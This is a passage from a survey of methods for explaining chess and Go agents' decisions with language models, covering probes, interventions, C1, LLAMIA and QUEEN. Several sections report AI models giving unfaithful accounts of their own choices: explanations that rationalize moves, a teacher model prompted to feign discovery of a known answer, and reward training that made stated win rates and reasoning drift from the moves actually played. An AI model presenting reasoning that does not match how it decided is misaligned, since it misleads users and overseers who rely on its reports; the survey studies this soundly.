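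The evidence that the g2 pawn has this effect is much stronger than the evidence for why it does. Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn makes the network overvalue defence, partly by making White's queen appear protected. But when they applied double-strength suppression to the feature they associate with a protected queen, the mating move gained only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 when they removed the pawn feature.

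Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves in many positions. On average, the two sets overlapped by 7%. An explanation of why one move ranked above the other would therefore have to cover two largely separate sets of features. It would also be incomplete, because the substitutes only approximate the original layers.

### Finding a move but playing another

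Even a future move that passes a patching test may belong to a plan the network does not follow. Sandmann and colleagues applied Leela's policy head to the hidden states of earlier layers to see which move the network would have ranked first if it had stopped there. In the g3 puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, layer 9 favoured checks, and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move. The knight sacrifice ranked first only at the end.

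In other puzzles, the network ranked the winning move first at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these, which they call *forgotten puzzles*. When they repeated the look-ahead tests, the results resembled those for solved puzzles. Probes decoded the player's next move in the winning line with up to 79% accuracy (90% for solved puzzles), and disturbing that line lowered the probability of the winning first move. The move the network played instead was a quiet move in 68.3% of cases.

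The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safety. To test this, they shifted the hidden state late in the network so that the opponent's threats counted for less, and the network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 that it had previously failed, but it also failed 129 that it had previously solved. These results support the researchers' explanation, though they do not know how the network implements the preference.

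A future move encoded in the network therefore helps explain the agent's choice only if it affects the probability of the move the agent actually plays, not just of some other move. Probes and interventions could both support the claim "The agent is preparing a mating attack" even when that is the wrong reason for a quiet king move. The choice of layer also matters, because in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles the winning move was still ranked first until the last step of the final layer. Harini and colleagues' bridge takes its hidden state from the layer before the final one, so it could pass on signs of an attack that the agent drops before choosing its move.

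### Concepts without names

Most of the concepts so far have names, partly because researchers looked for named concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not have. They used both the network and its search to find a vector for each concept, with as few non-zero entries as possible. They kept only concepts that helped another network solve a task and that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.

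In one example, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue their attack on the king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. After four top grandmasters studied positions like this one along with AlphaZero's moves, their own moves matched AlphaZero's more often than before.

Schut and colleagues write that communicating such concepts may require new language. They avoided this problem by teaching the grandmasters with examples and relying on them to generalize. The grandmasters' improvement suggests that people can learn something from these concepts, although four players are a small sample, and a player can learn to find a type of move without understanding what the vector encodes. The improvement also does not show that the concept caused AlphaZero's choice in any given position.

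A system that writes explanations will have to describe some concepts that already have names and others that don't. Monroe and colleagues found features for forks and pins, which commentators already have words for, in a network trained to predict human moves. The researchers understood other features only after seeing which squares they were active on. Describing one of these takes a phrase that refers to the board, such as "the squares this rook guards along its row". Lin and colleagues could not interpret some features at all, and they report that language models label features unreliably even when given the board and the active squares.

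A language model that has to describe a feature will probably use the nearest familiar term, such as "king safety", even if the term only partly matches. The description would then sound more precise than the evidence allows. Where no word fits, a system could show the reader other positions that involve the same concept, as Schut and colleagues did.

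## Giving a language model the agent's output as text

Many systems explain an agent's moves without using its hidden state. They run the agent, write its moves, evaluations and lines of play as text, and prompt a language model to explain them. This works with any engine, and with language models that outsiders can use only by sending them text. But the explanation can draw only on that text and on what the language model learned about the game in training.

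### What the input contains and leaves out

For the g3 puzzle, the input might look like the list below. The fields come from a prompt that *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used to create training text for C1, a chess model.

- Side to move: Black
- Pieces: White king h1, White pawn h2, Black queen d4, Black rook e6, Black knight f5, and so on
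- Solution: f5g3
- Principal variation: f5g3, h2g3, e6h6
- Themes: sacrifice, mate in two
- Legal moves: f5g3, d4g1 and 36 others

Each move consists of a starting square and a destination. The full prompt also includes the opponent's last move, the puzzle's difficulty rating and a standard code for the whole position.

A capable language model can use this text to explain that the knight draws the h-pawn away so that the rook can mate, but it cannot tell why Leela's network gave the knight move 87.55%. A designer could add that probability, and the 1.35% for the second choice, but neither shows how the network computed it. In the position where Lin and colleagues found that a pawn on g2 suppressed a mating move, a list of moves and probabilities would have shown that the network ranked the mate too low, but not that the pawn was the reason.

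Harini and colleagues use the term *verbalization debt* for the performance lost when a language model receives the agent's text output but not its hidden state. Relying on evaluations can also lead the language model to emphasize the wrong moves. When one version of their system narrated whole games, it focused on evaluation changes of 0.1 to 0.3 pawns, which human commentators ignore, and missed sacrifices and quiet winning moves that barely changed the evaluation. Some systems, such as the one in *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), let the language model query Stockfish while it writes, which gives it more lines and evaluations, but still only as text.

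### Taking the verdict from an engine

Internet forums have plenty of chess commentary, mostly by amateurs. In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022), Lee, Wu and colleagues wanted a language model to learn the amateurs' phrasing but take its judgements from the chess engine Leela.

They collected 373,919 moves with comments from one forum. For each move, they wrote out the game so far, the square of every piece and every attack by one piece on another. They also extracted *tags* from each comment to record the commenter's claims, such as whether the move was excellent or a blunder and which other move would have been better. The models that extracted these tags were trained on between 610 and 1,800 hand-labelled comments and scored between 67% and 73% on new ones. They then trained BART, a small language model, to write comments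 that matched the position, the move and the tags.

When the finished system comments on a new move m, Leela supplies the tags. Its preferred move m* becomes the suggested alternative, and the quality tag depends on

P(win after m*) − P(win after m)

A difference of zero means that m was as good as Leela's choice, and a large difference means that m was a blunder. The language model can therefore report the evaluation of a player much stronger than any in its training data.

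Lee and colleagues asked people who could solve simple checkmate puzzles to compare commentaries, with 100 samples for each of three types of comment. These judges preferred the new system to one from 2018 in 72% to 75% of the samples. They preferred it to the same language model without the tags in only 54% to 59%, which could be chance with so few samples. Much of the improvement over the older system may therefore have come from the better language model and the description of the board, not from Leela.

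In one example, the system correctly marked a move as good and then gave a false reason, that two white rooks could not move. The verdict came from Leela, but BART based the reason on what forum users tend to write about moves they like, which makes it a rationalization. Lee and colleagues noticed that such errors often concerned things missing from the input, such as future positions.

### Naming the concepts that a move changes

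Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, tried to get the reasons from the network as well. Their method uses linear probes like those of McGrath and colleagues:

1. Take 21 concepts from Stockfish 8, such as king safety and mobility, and score 200,000 positions on each. For each concept, keep the top 5% and the bottom 5%.
2. Run Leela on these positions and find the flat boundary that best separates the high-scoring hidden states from the low-scoring ones. The vector w at right angles to the boundary represents the concept.
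3. For the move to be explained, compute w · h(after) − w · h(before) for every concept, where h is the hidden state, and select the concepts that change most.
4. Give the names of these concepts to GPT-4o, together with the position, the move, an engine's evaluation and a list of attacks on the opponent's pieces.

Although the concepts come from the hidden state, only their names reach the language model, so this is still a text channel.

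Five experienced players judged comments on 50 moves. They rated correctness on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1, and marked the kinds of error they found:

| | GPT-4o alone | With engine evaluation | With evaluation and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Illegal moves or non-existent pieces | 46% | 28% | 20% |
| Wrong about an immediate advantage | 46% | 40% | 26% |
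| Wrong about a long-term advantage | 28% | 26% | 28% |
| Wrong about how good the move or position is | 32% | 30% | 34% |

With the concepts, GPT-4o's comments were about as correct as those by forum users, which scored 0.62. The players also found GPT-4o's comments more relevant and complete. But the concepts helped only with the simpler errors, and GPT-4o was wrong about long-term advantages and overall evaluations as often as before.

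Kim and colleagues give two reasons for taking concepts from Leela even though Stockfish's formulas are more accurate. Leela may encode knowledge that people lack, and its concepts may reveal its defects. Such knowledge cannot be found here because all 21 concepts come from Stockfish. Revealing Leela's defects would require interventions as well as probes.

The ranking in step 3 measures what a move changes, which may not be why the player chose it. In one example, Black moves the queen to d3. The concept-guided comment is that the queen supports a far-advanced pawn on c3, while a forum user commented on exchanging rooks. Both may be good reasons for the move, but neither can explain a decision by Leela, because the moves came from games on the forum. The system uses Leela to describe the effects of other players' moves.

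### Describing a decision tree fitted to behaviour

Another approach starts from a record of what the agent does. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, assume that an observer can record an agent's situations and actions but cannot look inside it. They proceed in three steps:

1. Fit a decision tree to the record. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in an action, such as "Is there a victim in this room?" Fitting means choosing questions so that the tree picks the same actions as the agent.
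2. Follow the tree for the current state and write out the questions and answers along the path.
3. Give this path to GPT-4 with a description of the task and a few examples, and ask it why the agent acted as it did.

The test was a simulated rescue in 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The two agents cooperate and have no opponent. Each of 32 participants compared explanations of ten actions. They preferred GPT-4's text to sentences filled in directly from the path, but did not prefer a human expert's explanations to GPT-4's.

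A longer study gives better evidence about accuracy. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the researchers wrote the agents' rules themselves, so they knew the real aims. One agent explored every room before it cleared any rubble or treated anyone. The researchers picked 20 states in which its action would also have suited an agent that helped victims straight away. GPT-4 identified the real strategy in 18 of them when it was given the path from the tree. It never did so when it was given a sample of the agent's past actions instead, or no information about the agent's behaviour. In those cases it described the agent as trying to rescue people as soon as possible.

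A language model that lacks information about an agent will therefore tend to describe the agent as sensible. The experiment also suggests that giving the model the right text can prevent this error, at least in a simple task with few strategies.

The explanations also helped people predict an agent's next action. The 29 participants' odds of being right were about four times as high with a tree-based explanation as with none. Explanations based on samples of past actions helped significantly less, but participants liked them just as much. Some participants accepted such an explanation even though they knew it did not fit this agent, because it could have fitted another. Participants also could not reliably spot false statements.

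A decision tree can choose the same actions as an agent for different reasons. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues wrote only that the agent "may have" reasoned with the tree's rules, and in 2025 they added that no explanation fitted afterwards is guaranteed to represent the agent's real process. They argue that an explanation need only be faithful enough to be useful. That standard suits predicting the agent's actions better than finding its faults.

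The method has had little testing against opponents. The 2025 study includes Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the agent, but only a language model ranked those explanations. GPT-4's tree-based explanations ranked first for correctness 32% of the time, compared with 40% for those it wrote without any information about the agent's behaviour. Chess would probably be harder. A tree can use only features that someone has listed, so the list would have to include features such as "the rook can mate on h6 once the pawn has gone". An opponent can also steer the agent into states unlike those in the record, where the tree may no longer match the agent's behaviour.

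### C1 and feigned discovery

Tang and colleagues give a language model the engine's output as text to produce training data for C1. Once trained, C1 writes a short analysis of a position and ends with a move, without help from an engine.

The researchers wanted to combine Stockfish's moves with a language model's prose. Earlier attempts to improve language models at chess by rewarding correct moves had brought little benefit. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the models' weak chess, because a model that almost never finds the right move gives the training nothing to reward. They therefore first taught a model to write chess analysis:

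1. Stockfish computes the best line for a puzzle.
2. A teacher model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, receives the fields listed earlier, including the solution. It writes four to ten sentences that lead to the solution as if it did not know it.
3. A student model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), learns to produce 39,609 of these analyses without seeing the solution, the line, the themes or the difficulty rating.
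4. The student writes 32 answers to each of a new set of puzzles. An answer earns 1 if its final move matches Stockfish's and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the kinds of answer that earned more than the others more likely.

Tang and colleagues call the second step *feigned discovery prompting*. The prompt asks the teacher to explain where the key pieces are, how they attack or defend one another, and why the opponent has no adequate answer. It forbids mentioning engine scores or themes, or "that you were given the solution".

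The teacher pretends not to know the answer because, Tang and colleagues argue, a student who saw it openly justify a known answer would learn to justify answers rather than find them. A teacher that followed Stockfish's line too closely would only repeat the moves, while one that explored too freely would start to invent things. In an experiment with 8,000 training examples, students taught with the pretence solved 20.1% of the test puzzles, compared with 16.3% for students taught without it.

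The student solved almost no puzzles before training. It solved 40.9% of the 900 test puzzles after learning from the teacher's text, and 48.1% after training with the rewards. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.8% when it had to find the moves itself. The best model in the comparison, GPT-5, solved 76.7%. C1's answers averaged 178 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 6,418 for the teacher's.

Whether C1 outperforms its teacher, Gemini, depends on how the puzzles were chosen. On 500 puzzles chosen by tactical theme, C1 solved 53.6% and Gemini 38.0%. On the other 400, chosen by difficulty, Gemini was slightly ahead, with about 44% to C1's 41%. Tang and colleagues had balanced C1's training across tactical themes, which may explain the difference.

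### Whether C1's explanations are faithful

Tang and colleagues write that their method lets small models generate "faithful, grounded explanations". But when they discuss the prompt, they use "faithfulness" to mean staying close to Stockfish's line, so the term concerns the best play rather than the computation behind a choice.

The teacher's text does not describe Stockfish's computation, because the teacher saw only the resulting line, not the alternatives Stockfish searched and rejected. The text also gives a false account, by design, of how the teacher reached the move, since the teacher took the move from the prompt.

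C1's own explanations could be faithful, since C1 has to find the move itself and writes its analysis before the move, and a language model's earlier words can affect its later ones. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, found that inserting an explanation from a different puzzle made a language model less likely to choose the right move. But C1 may instead recognize the move from the position and write an analysis that suits it, in its teacher's style. To tell which is happening, an experimenter could change C1's analysis partway through and see whether the move changes, as in Foutter and colleagues' test of mechanistic faithfulness. Tang and colleagues report no such test and treat the accuracy of the first move as "a proxy for the quality of its internal reasoning".

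The reward does not check the analysis either. An answer earns 1 if it ends with the right move and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not its analysis is sound. Two other studies of chess-playing language models suggest what can happen under such a reward.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, first trained a model to compare three candidate moves, giving a likely continuation and a win rate for each. They then rewarded it for correct final moves. Accuracy rose from 21.2% to 53.4%, but the average error in the stated win rates grew from 31 to 45 percentage points. The share of positions in which the model chose the move it had rated highest fell from 96.1% to 72.1%. When the researchers also rewarded statements that a program could verify, accuracy was almost unchanged at 53.6%, the win-rate error fell to 22 points, and the final move matched the text 97.8%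 of the time.

In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) found that rewarding a model for correct answers can disconnect its answers from its reasoning, depending on its earlier training. They first trained one version of their model to name the best move and another to write out a line of four to six plies with an evaluation. After both were rewarded for correct answers, the version trained on single moves often gave answers unconnected to its reasoning, according to a language model acting as judge, while the version trained on lines mostly gave answers that matched its reasoning. The rewards also reduced false statements in the reasoning, although they didn't depend on whether those statements were true.

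The two studies don't settle how well C1's analysis matches its choice. C1's training text explains lines, so C1 may be closer to the second model. But Kim, Wang and colleagues' model also learned from lines, and its text still came to match its moves less closely.

The rewards raised C1's accuracy on beginner puzzles from 51% to 65%, but its accuracy on expert puzzles fell from 26% to 22%. With 100 puzzles at each level, the drop could be due to chance. Tang and colleagues suggest that on harder puzzles the written reasoning "may not faithfully capture the underlying logic". Readers are most likely to need explanations of these harder positions.

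The results show that a small model can learn a useful amount of chess from a teacher's prose. In about half the puzzles, C1 gives the right move after a short analysis that a learner can follow and check on a board. The accuracy figures do not measure how many of the statements in those analyses are true.

C1 also plays poorly outside puzzles. Bhaskar and colleagues had it play 32 full games against eight engines, and it lost all of them. Even the weakest engine was rated about 1978, so the losses show only that C1 is well below that level. Tang and colleagues had also trained C1 only for puzzles. On 1,000 positions from ordinary human games, C1 avoided a serious mistake 38.8% of the time, compared with 43.2% in tactical puzzles. The other models tested all did better in ordinary positions than in puzzles, because an ordinary position usually has more than one acceptable move.

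Bhaskar and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Sol grade the explanations from 1 to 5. C1 scored 4.94 for fluency, almost as high as the largest models, but 2.16 for its use of chess concepts, the lowest of the five systems. A reader therefore cannot judge C1's analysis by its fluency.

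## Projecting the agent's hidden state into a language model

Some systems feed the agent's hidden state into the text generator, rather than only a text version of the agent's output. The generator learns during training which information to use from the hidden state, so designers don't have to choose in advance which moves or concepts to write out.

### Early systems

Two studies tried to explain an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player's character eats dots while ghosts chase it: Wang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Verbal Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2019), and Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System*. The researchers did not want to train on human remarks, because the explainer would then learn how people interpret the agent. They started from the agent's Q-values,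 its estimates of the reward that each action will bring. To measure how much an object matters to an action a, they painted the object out of the picture and calculated

Q(picture without the object, a) − Q(picture, a)

This should be positive for a ghost, since the agent can expect to do better without it, and negative for a dot. Hand-written rules produced sentences about the objects with the largest effects, such as one saying that Pac-Man moves down "because he wants to eat the edible ghost in the lower-left".

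The explainer learned from these sentences. One network encoded the last five frames of the game as 90 small grids of numbers, and another generated the explanation word by word. An attention step reweighted the grids before each word, so that "left" could depend on different features from "ghost". The encoder was separate from the agent. The 2019 explainer received only the game images, and on new images it gave the correct direction of movement 64% of the time. The 2020 version also received the measured effects of the objects, which do come from the agent. Its text scored 0.50 for word overlap with the rules' sentences, compared with 0.49 for a version without this input. People rated its explanations 5.08 out of 7, compared with 4.93 for a picture of the same effects.

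The rules also covered less than a quarter of the frames. They skipped any frame in which the agent's action fitted none of the expected motives, so the explainer's training data contained no examples of the agent behaving strangely. The explainer still generates a reason for every frame, and its reason for a strange action will probably be a rationalization.

*Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (Zang, Yu and Wan, 2019) connects a text generator to a network that chooses moves. The generator takes as input the hidden state from which the engine computes its policy and value. To compare moves, it also uses the state after the engine's preferred move, and to discuss plans, it uses the states along a line the engine plays against itself.

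Zang and colleagues first trained the engine on 36 million moves by strong amateurs and on its own games, and then trained it together with the text generator. The engine's part of the objective is

−log p(m | b) + (v − v′)²

where m is the move played on board b, v is the engine's estimate of the chance of winning and v′ is the actual result. The generator adds −log p(y | b, m), where y is a forum user's comment on the move.

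Paid judges who played chess well rated the best version 3.91 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.51 for insight, about the same as the forum users' own comments (3.88 and 3.58). Fixed templates scored 4.03 for accuracy but only 3.02 for insight. Replacing a weaker engine with a stronger one increased the overlap with human comments in all five comment categories, which suggests the generator benefited from the engine's chess knowledge.

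However, joint training is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain an existing agent, because it changes the engine's hidden state to make comments easier to predict. The state may then hold information that helps the generator but doesn't affect the engine's moves.

### How LLAMIA reads a chess network

The system that Harini and colleagues built, LLAMIA, avoids this problem by freezing the agent, so that training never changes it. The agent is BT4, the Leela network in which Lin and colleagues found that a pawn on g2 suppressed a mating move. The language model is Qwen3, in versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The bridge between them is a three-layer network, which the researchers call LatentBridge. For a position s,

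h = G(s)

z = H(h)

Here G is BT4 up to its second-to-last layer, h is a vector of 1,024 numbers, H is the bridge, and z is a set of 32 vectors. Each of these has the same length as the vectors that the language model uses for words, which is 5,120 numbers in the largest version. The language model processes them as if they were 32 extra tokens in its input, although they match no word in its vocabulary. (Bhaskar and colleagues' QUEEN uses cross-attention instead, in which the language model looks up the encoder's vectors without placing them among its words.)

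The 32 vectors together have 163,840 numbers, but they contain no more information about the position than the 1,024 numbers the bridge takes as input. The bridge only converts that information into a form the language model can use.

A more serious loss of information may occur before the bridge. Lin and colleagues describe BT4 as having a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 65,536 numbers in total. Harini and colleagues treat the state as a single vector of 1,024 numbers and do not explain how they reduce it. The method matters for explanations because Jenner and colleagues found evidence of a later mating move in the vector of the square where the piece would land. Averaging over the squares could preserve signs that a mate is coming but blur where on the board it would happen.

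LLAMIA can also get BT4's assessment of positions that are not on the board. It has tools for making a move, taking it back and requesting an assessment of the resulting position. Each reply contains the 32 vectors and a short text listing the leading moves with their probabilities and values. In the g3 puzzle, for example, LLAMIA could request an assessment of the starting position, try the rook retreat to e8, request another assessment, undo the rook move, and then try the knight sacrifice. The language model decides when to make these requests.

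### Two stages of training

At first the language model can make nothing of the 32 vectors. The first stage of training therefore adjusts only the bridge, and leaves both BT4 and the language model unchanged. Harini and colleagues ran BT4 on 5 million positions from Lichess and recorded its hidden state and its top move m. They then trained the bridge to minimize the average of

−log p(m | z, question)

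where p is the probability that the language model gives to m when it reads the vectors and a question such as "top move?". Training examples also asked for an evaluation, the main line, some legal moves or a short description. The only way to reduce this error is to produce vectors from which the frozen language model can recover BT4's output. This stage therefore ties the vectors to what the agent does, though not to why it does it.

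The second stage trains the bridge and the language model together by *reinforcement learning*, the reward-based training that C1 also received. The method, called DAPO, works as follows:

1. The language model writes eight answers to the same prompt, and each gets a reward R.
2. Each answer gets an *advantage*, A = (R − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation). If eight commentaries average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, one that scores 0.7 has an advantage of 2.
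3. For each token the model wrote, let r be the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. Training increases the average of min(r · A, clip(r) · A), where clip(r) keeps r between 0.8 and 1.28.

The third step raises the probability of every token in a better-than-average answer and lowers it in a worse one. The limits on r remove the incentive to change a token's probability much further in a single update. The calculation leaves out the 32 vectors because the language model did not generate them. The bridge still learns, because the probabilities of the later tokens depend on its output.

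The reward differs by task. For predicting human moves, it depends on how highly LLAMIA ranks the move the person played. For ranking puzzles, it depends on how close LLAMIA comes to the puzzles' actual difficulty or popularity. For explanations of single moves and commentary on whole games, it comes mainly from *G-eval*, in which GPT-4o grades the text on qualities such as relevance, completeness and fluency. None of the rewards measures whether a stated reason matches BT4's computation.

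### The text-only twin

To find out what the vectors add, Harini and colleagues trained a second system, LLAMIA-Verb, with the same language model, chess network, training data and rewards as LLAMIA. It receives BT4's leading moves, evaluations, main lines, and chances of a win, draw or loss as text, but no vectors. Verbalization debt is LLAMIA's score minus LLAMIA-Verb's score. The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter versions and two control systems.

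| Task | No engine | Board encoder | Text only | LLAMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a person's move | 34% | 39% | 45% | 53% |
| The same, in unusual games | 19% | 28% | 39% | 49% |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Rank puzzles by interest | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Explain a move (word overlap) | 16.1 | 23.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Comment on a game (G-eval) | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

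The "unusual games" are games by grandmasters, games played under time pressure, or games between players with very different ratings. The puzzle scores are rank correlations, where 1 means the system ordered the puzzles correctly and 0 means its order was unrelated to the correct one. The measure of interest comes from Lichess users' votes.

The gap is 0.44 for ranking puzzles by interest and 0.35 for commentary. A larger language model did not close it. On interest, LLAMIA with 4 billion parameters scored 0.38, while the twin with 14 billion scored 0.08. GPT-5, which received Leela's output as text but was not trained on these tasks, scored 0.10 on interest and 0.55 on commentary.

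Some of these figures are uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. LLAMIA's score for difficulty is 0.71 in one table and 0.67 in another, its word overlap for explaining moves is 45.8 or 50.3, and its accuracy in unusual games is 49% or 57%. It outperforms the twin by a wide margin in every case.

The size of the debt is better supported than the explanation for it. Harini and colleagues argue that how interesting a puzzle is depends on how BT4 spreads its probability over all the legal moves and how the values of those moves differ, and that no text output carries this information. But the probabilities and values are lists of numbers, and a longer reply could include them all. The researchers do not report a twin that receives the complete lists. Their comparison therefore measures the debt for one particular summary, about 150 tokens long, and a better summary might reduce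 it.

The two systems also learned to use BT4 differently. GPT-4o sorted 500 examples per task by how the language model had used the agent. The twin simply followed BT4's top recommendation in 62% to 76% of cases on every task. When LLAMIA wrote commentary, its most common approach (40% of cases) was to try a hypothetical move, get BT4's assessment and compare the results. Neither the rewards nor the instructions specifically required this approach.

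Such comparisons are useful for contrastive explanations. With reinforcement learning, LLAMIA's overlap with human comments that compare moves rose from 41.3 to 56.6, while the twin's rose only from 35.9 to 38.5.

### Whether the gain comes from the agent

LLAMIA might do better than its twin for reasons other than BT4's knowledge, either because training on chess data taught the language model enough or because 32 extra vectors gave it more room to compute. The two controls in the table address these possibilities. The first had the same kind of training but no engine. The second received 32 vectors from ChessCLIP, a network that encodes the board but does not supply a playing agent's policy or values. Both scored below the text-only twin on commentary, and neither could rank puzzles by interest.

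Harini and colleagues also retrained LLAMIA with some of its 32 vectors swapped for the corresponding vectors from unrelated examples. With four swapped, the score for interest fell from 0.52 to 0.46, and with eight it fell to 0.38. The score for commentary fell from 0.75 to 0.70 and then to 0.63. The number of vectors stayed the same, so their content must matter. The researchers describe this as a collapse towards the twin's level, but LLAMIA was still well ahead of the twin with eight vectors swapped, the most they report.

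Two more experiments support the same conclusion. LLAMIA did almost as well when it received BT4's vectors but no text from it, scoring 0.52 on interest and 0.73 on commentary. When the researchers replaced BT4 with weaker Leela networks and retrained the rest of the system, the commentary score fell as the networks got weaker, reaching 0.52 for one rated about 2000.

One result is hard to fit into this account. Harini and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to do some of the same tasks directly from BT4's state, and it did poorly. It matched people's moves 14% of the time, and its rank correlations were 0.15 for difficulty and −0.07 for interest. They infer that the state does not directly encode these human judgements, so a language model has to interpret it.

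This may be true of interest, but it doesn't explain the 14% well. Stockfish's preferred move matches the human one 39% of the time, so a network that recovered a strong engine's choice should do about as well. Perhaps the small network was too weak or badly trained, or perhaps the reduction to 1,024 numbers discards much of what determines BT4's move. The second would be a problem for explanations, because the language model would be working from a state that lacks part of the decision. But a simple probe on the same layer could find the best move two plies ahead 89% of the time, which counts against that possibility.

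Together, the controls are good evidence that LLAMIA's performance depends on the agent's state, but they don't show how the language model uses that state.

### Twelve players judge the commentary

The researchers also asked people to judge the commentary, because automatic grades are weak evidence of quality when the same grader supplied the training reward. They recruited 14 university chess club members, all rated at least 1700, and kept the 12 who could usually tell a program's play from a person's. Each of the 12 read commentary from LLAMIA and from the text-only twin on the same 15 positions, without knowing which system wrote each one.

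The players preferred LLAMIA's commentary in 72.2% of the 180 judgements and had no preference in another 10%. On a five-point scale, they gave it 4.30 for accuracy and 4.20 for insight, compared with 3.20 and 2.50 for the twin. The 1.1-point gap in accuracy is large, although Harini and colleagues emphasize the larger gap in insight and at one point call the two systems' factual accuracy comparable. Some of the preference may reflect fewer mistakes about the board.

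In another part of the study, players read a commentary and then estimated who was winning, on a scale from −3 to 3. In simple positions, the correlation between their estimates and Stockfish's evaluations was 0.82 after reading LLAMIA's text and 0.79 after reading the twin's. In complex positions, it was 0.69 after reading LLAMIA's text, 0.28 after reading the twin's, and 0.15 for players who read no commentary.

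This is a better test than asking for preferences, because a fluent but misleading text should lower the score. It resembles a simulatability test, except that the readers were predicting Stockfish's evaluation instead of BT4's choice of move. A commentary could therefore help them a lot by correctly stating that White is winning, even without giving a good reason. The test also used only five positions at each level of complexity, so one or two unusual positions could account for much of the difference.

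GPT-4o's preferences agreed fairly well with the players' (a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o also tended to score longer commentaries higher.

### The same method in Go

To test whether the method works outside chess, Harini and colleagues connected a language model to KataGo, a leading Go program. KataGo's network represents each of the board's 361 points with 384 numbers. In this version, the bridge treats each point as a separate token, so it avoids the unexplained reduction to a single vector.

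The task was to predict the moves of human players at two levels, five kyu (an intermediate amateur) and five dan (a strong amateur). After training on 8,000 positions, the largest version correctly predicted 48% of the five-kyu moves and 50% of the five-dan moves, compared with 36% and 39% for its text-only counterpart. This general method matched a version of KataGo built specifically to imitate human players, which scored 46% and 50%.

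The advantage of vectors over text therefore also holds for a second game and a different agent. But the Go version predicted moves and wrote no explanations, so the evidence that vectors improve explanations comes only from chess.

### Whether the commentary gives the agent's reasons

Harini and colleagues write that LLAMIA can give other language models "indirect but faithful access" to an agent's expertise. The scores are better evidence that the models gain access to this expertise than that the access is faithful.

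One difficulty is that the moves to be explained come from human players, not the agent, as in Kim, Goh and colleagues' system. LLAMIA could use BT4's state to correctly predict that a player's bishop exchange will matter three moves later, without describing anything BT4 would have done.

The grades also don't measure whether the commentary explains BT4's choices. GPT-4o sees a human reference text and the engine's best lines, so it can reward a text for agreeing with a human commentator or with good play. Neither GPT-4o nor the 12 players had information about which features of BT4's state influenced a choice.

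LLAMIA's explanations can also mislead when they draw on hypothetical positions. Suppose LLAMIA tries the rook retreat in the g3 puzzle, requests an assessment, and finds that White is no longer in danger of mate. It can then correctly write that the retreat throws away the win. But BT4 without search evaluates only the current position, so it did not evaluate the position after the retreat when it assigned probabilities to the moves. LLAMIA would have found a good reason to prefer the knight move, and a reader could easily mistake it for the reason BT4 gave that move a high probability.

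The language model's explanations may also draw on its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied systems in which one language model, the verbalizer, describes another's hidden state. It first tested them on factual questions from earlier research, such as which currency a country uses. A verbalizer that read the hidden states answered 64% correctly, as did the same kind of model given only the original text. High scores on those questions therefore did not show that a verbalizer had learned anything about the other model.

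Li and colleagues then trained the target model on facts about invented people. When a person's name hinted at their country of origin, one verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that names no longer helped, it was right 3% of the time. In another experiment, they taught the facts only to the verbalizer. It gave those facts as answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, even though the hidden state came from a model that had never learned them.

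These experiments used language models with 8 billion parameters and no game-playing agents, and their verbalizers were trained differently from LLAMIA's. LLAMIA passes one control that the older tests failed. The version without an engine scored only 0.13 on commentary, so the language model clearly gets something useful from BT4. But it also receives the position as text and has learned from many human comments. A sentence about a weak king could come from BT4's state, from the board or from the way people usually comment on such positions, and the overall score cannot distinguish these sources.

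Li and colleagues suggest testing cases where the two models would give different answers. In chess, these would be positions that BT4 misjudges but the language model can still explain sensibly. The position with the pawn on g2 is a good candidate, because Lin and colleagues have already traced part of the error in BT4, the network LLAMIA uses. An experimenter could ask LLAMIA why BT4 ranks the pawn capture above the mating move, then remove the g2 feature inside BT4 while leaving the text description of the board unchanged, and ask again. If LLAMIA's explanations follow BT4's computation, the second explanation should change along with BT4's preference. An explanation that cites the same attacking chances both times would have to come from something other than that computation. Harini and colleagues do not report such a test.

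## A language model that plays the move it explains

QUEEN, which Bhaskar and colleagues published in October 2026, chooses its own move and explains it in the same text, whereas LLAMIA comments on moves that people played. QUEEN's output starts with a few paragraphs of analysis and ends with four labelled fields: the best move, a main line, a short list of promising moves and an evaluation. Because one model produces both the decision and the explanation, the explanation may help to produce the decision.

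### How QUEEN reads the chess network

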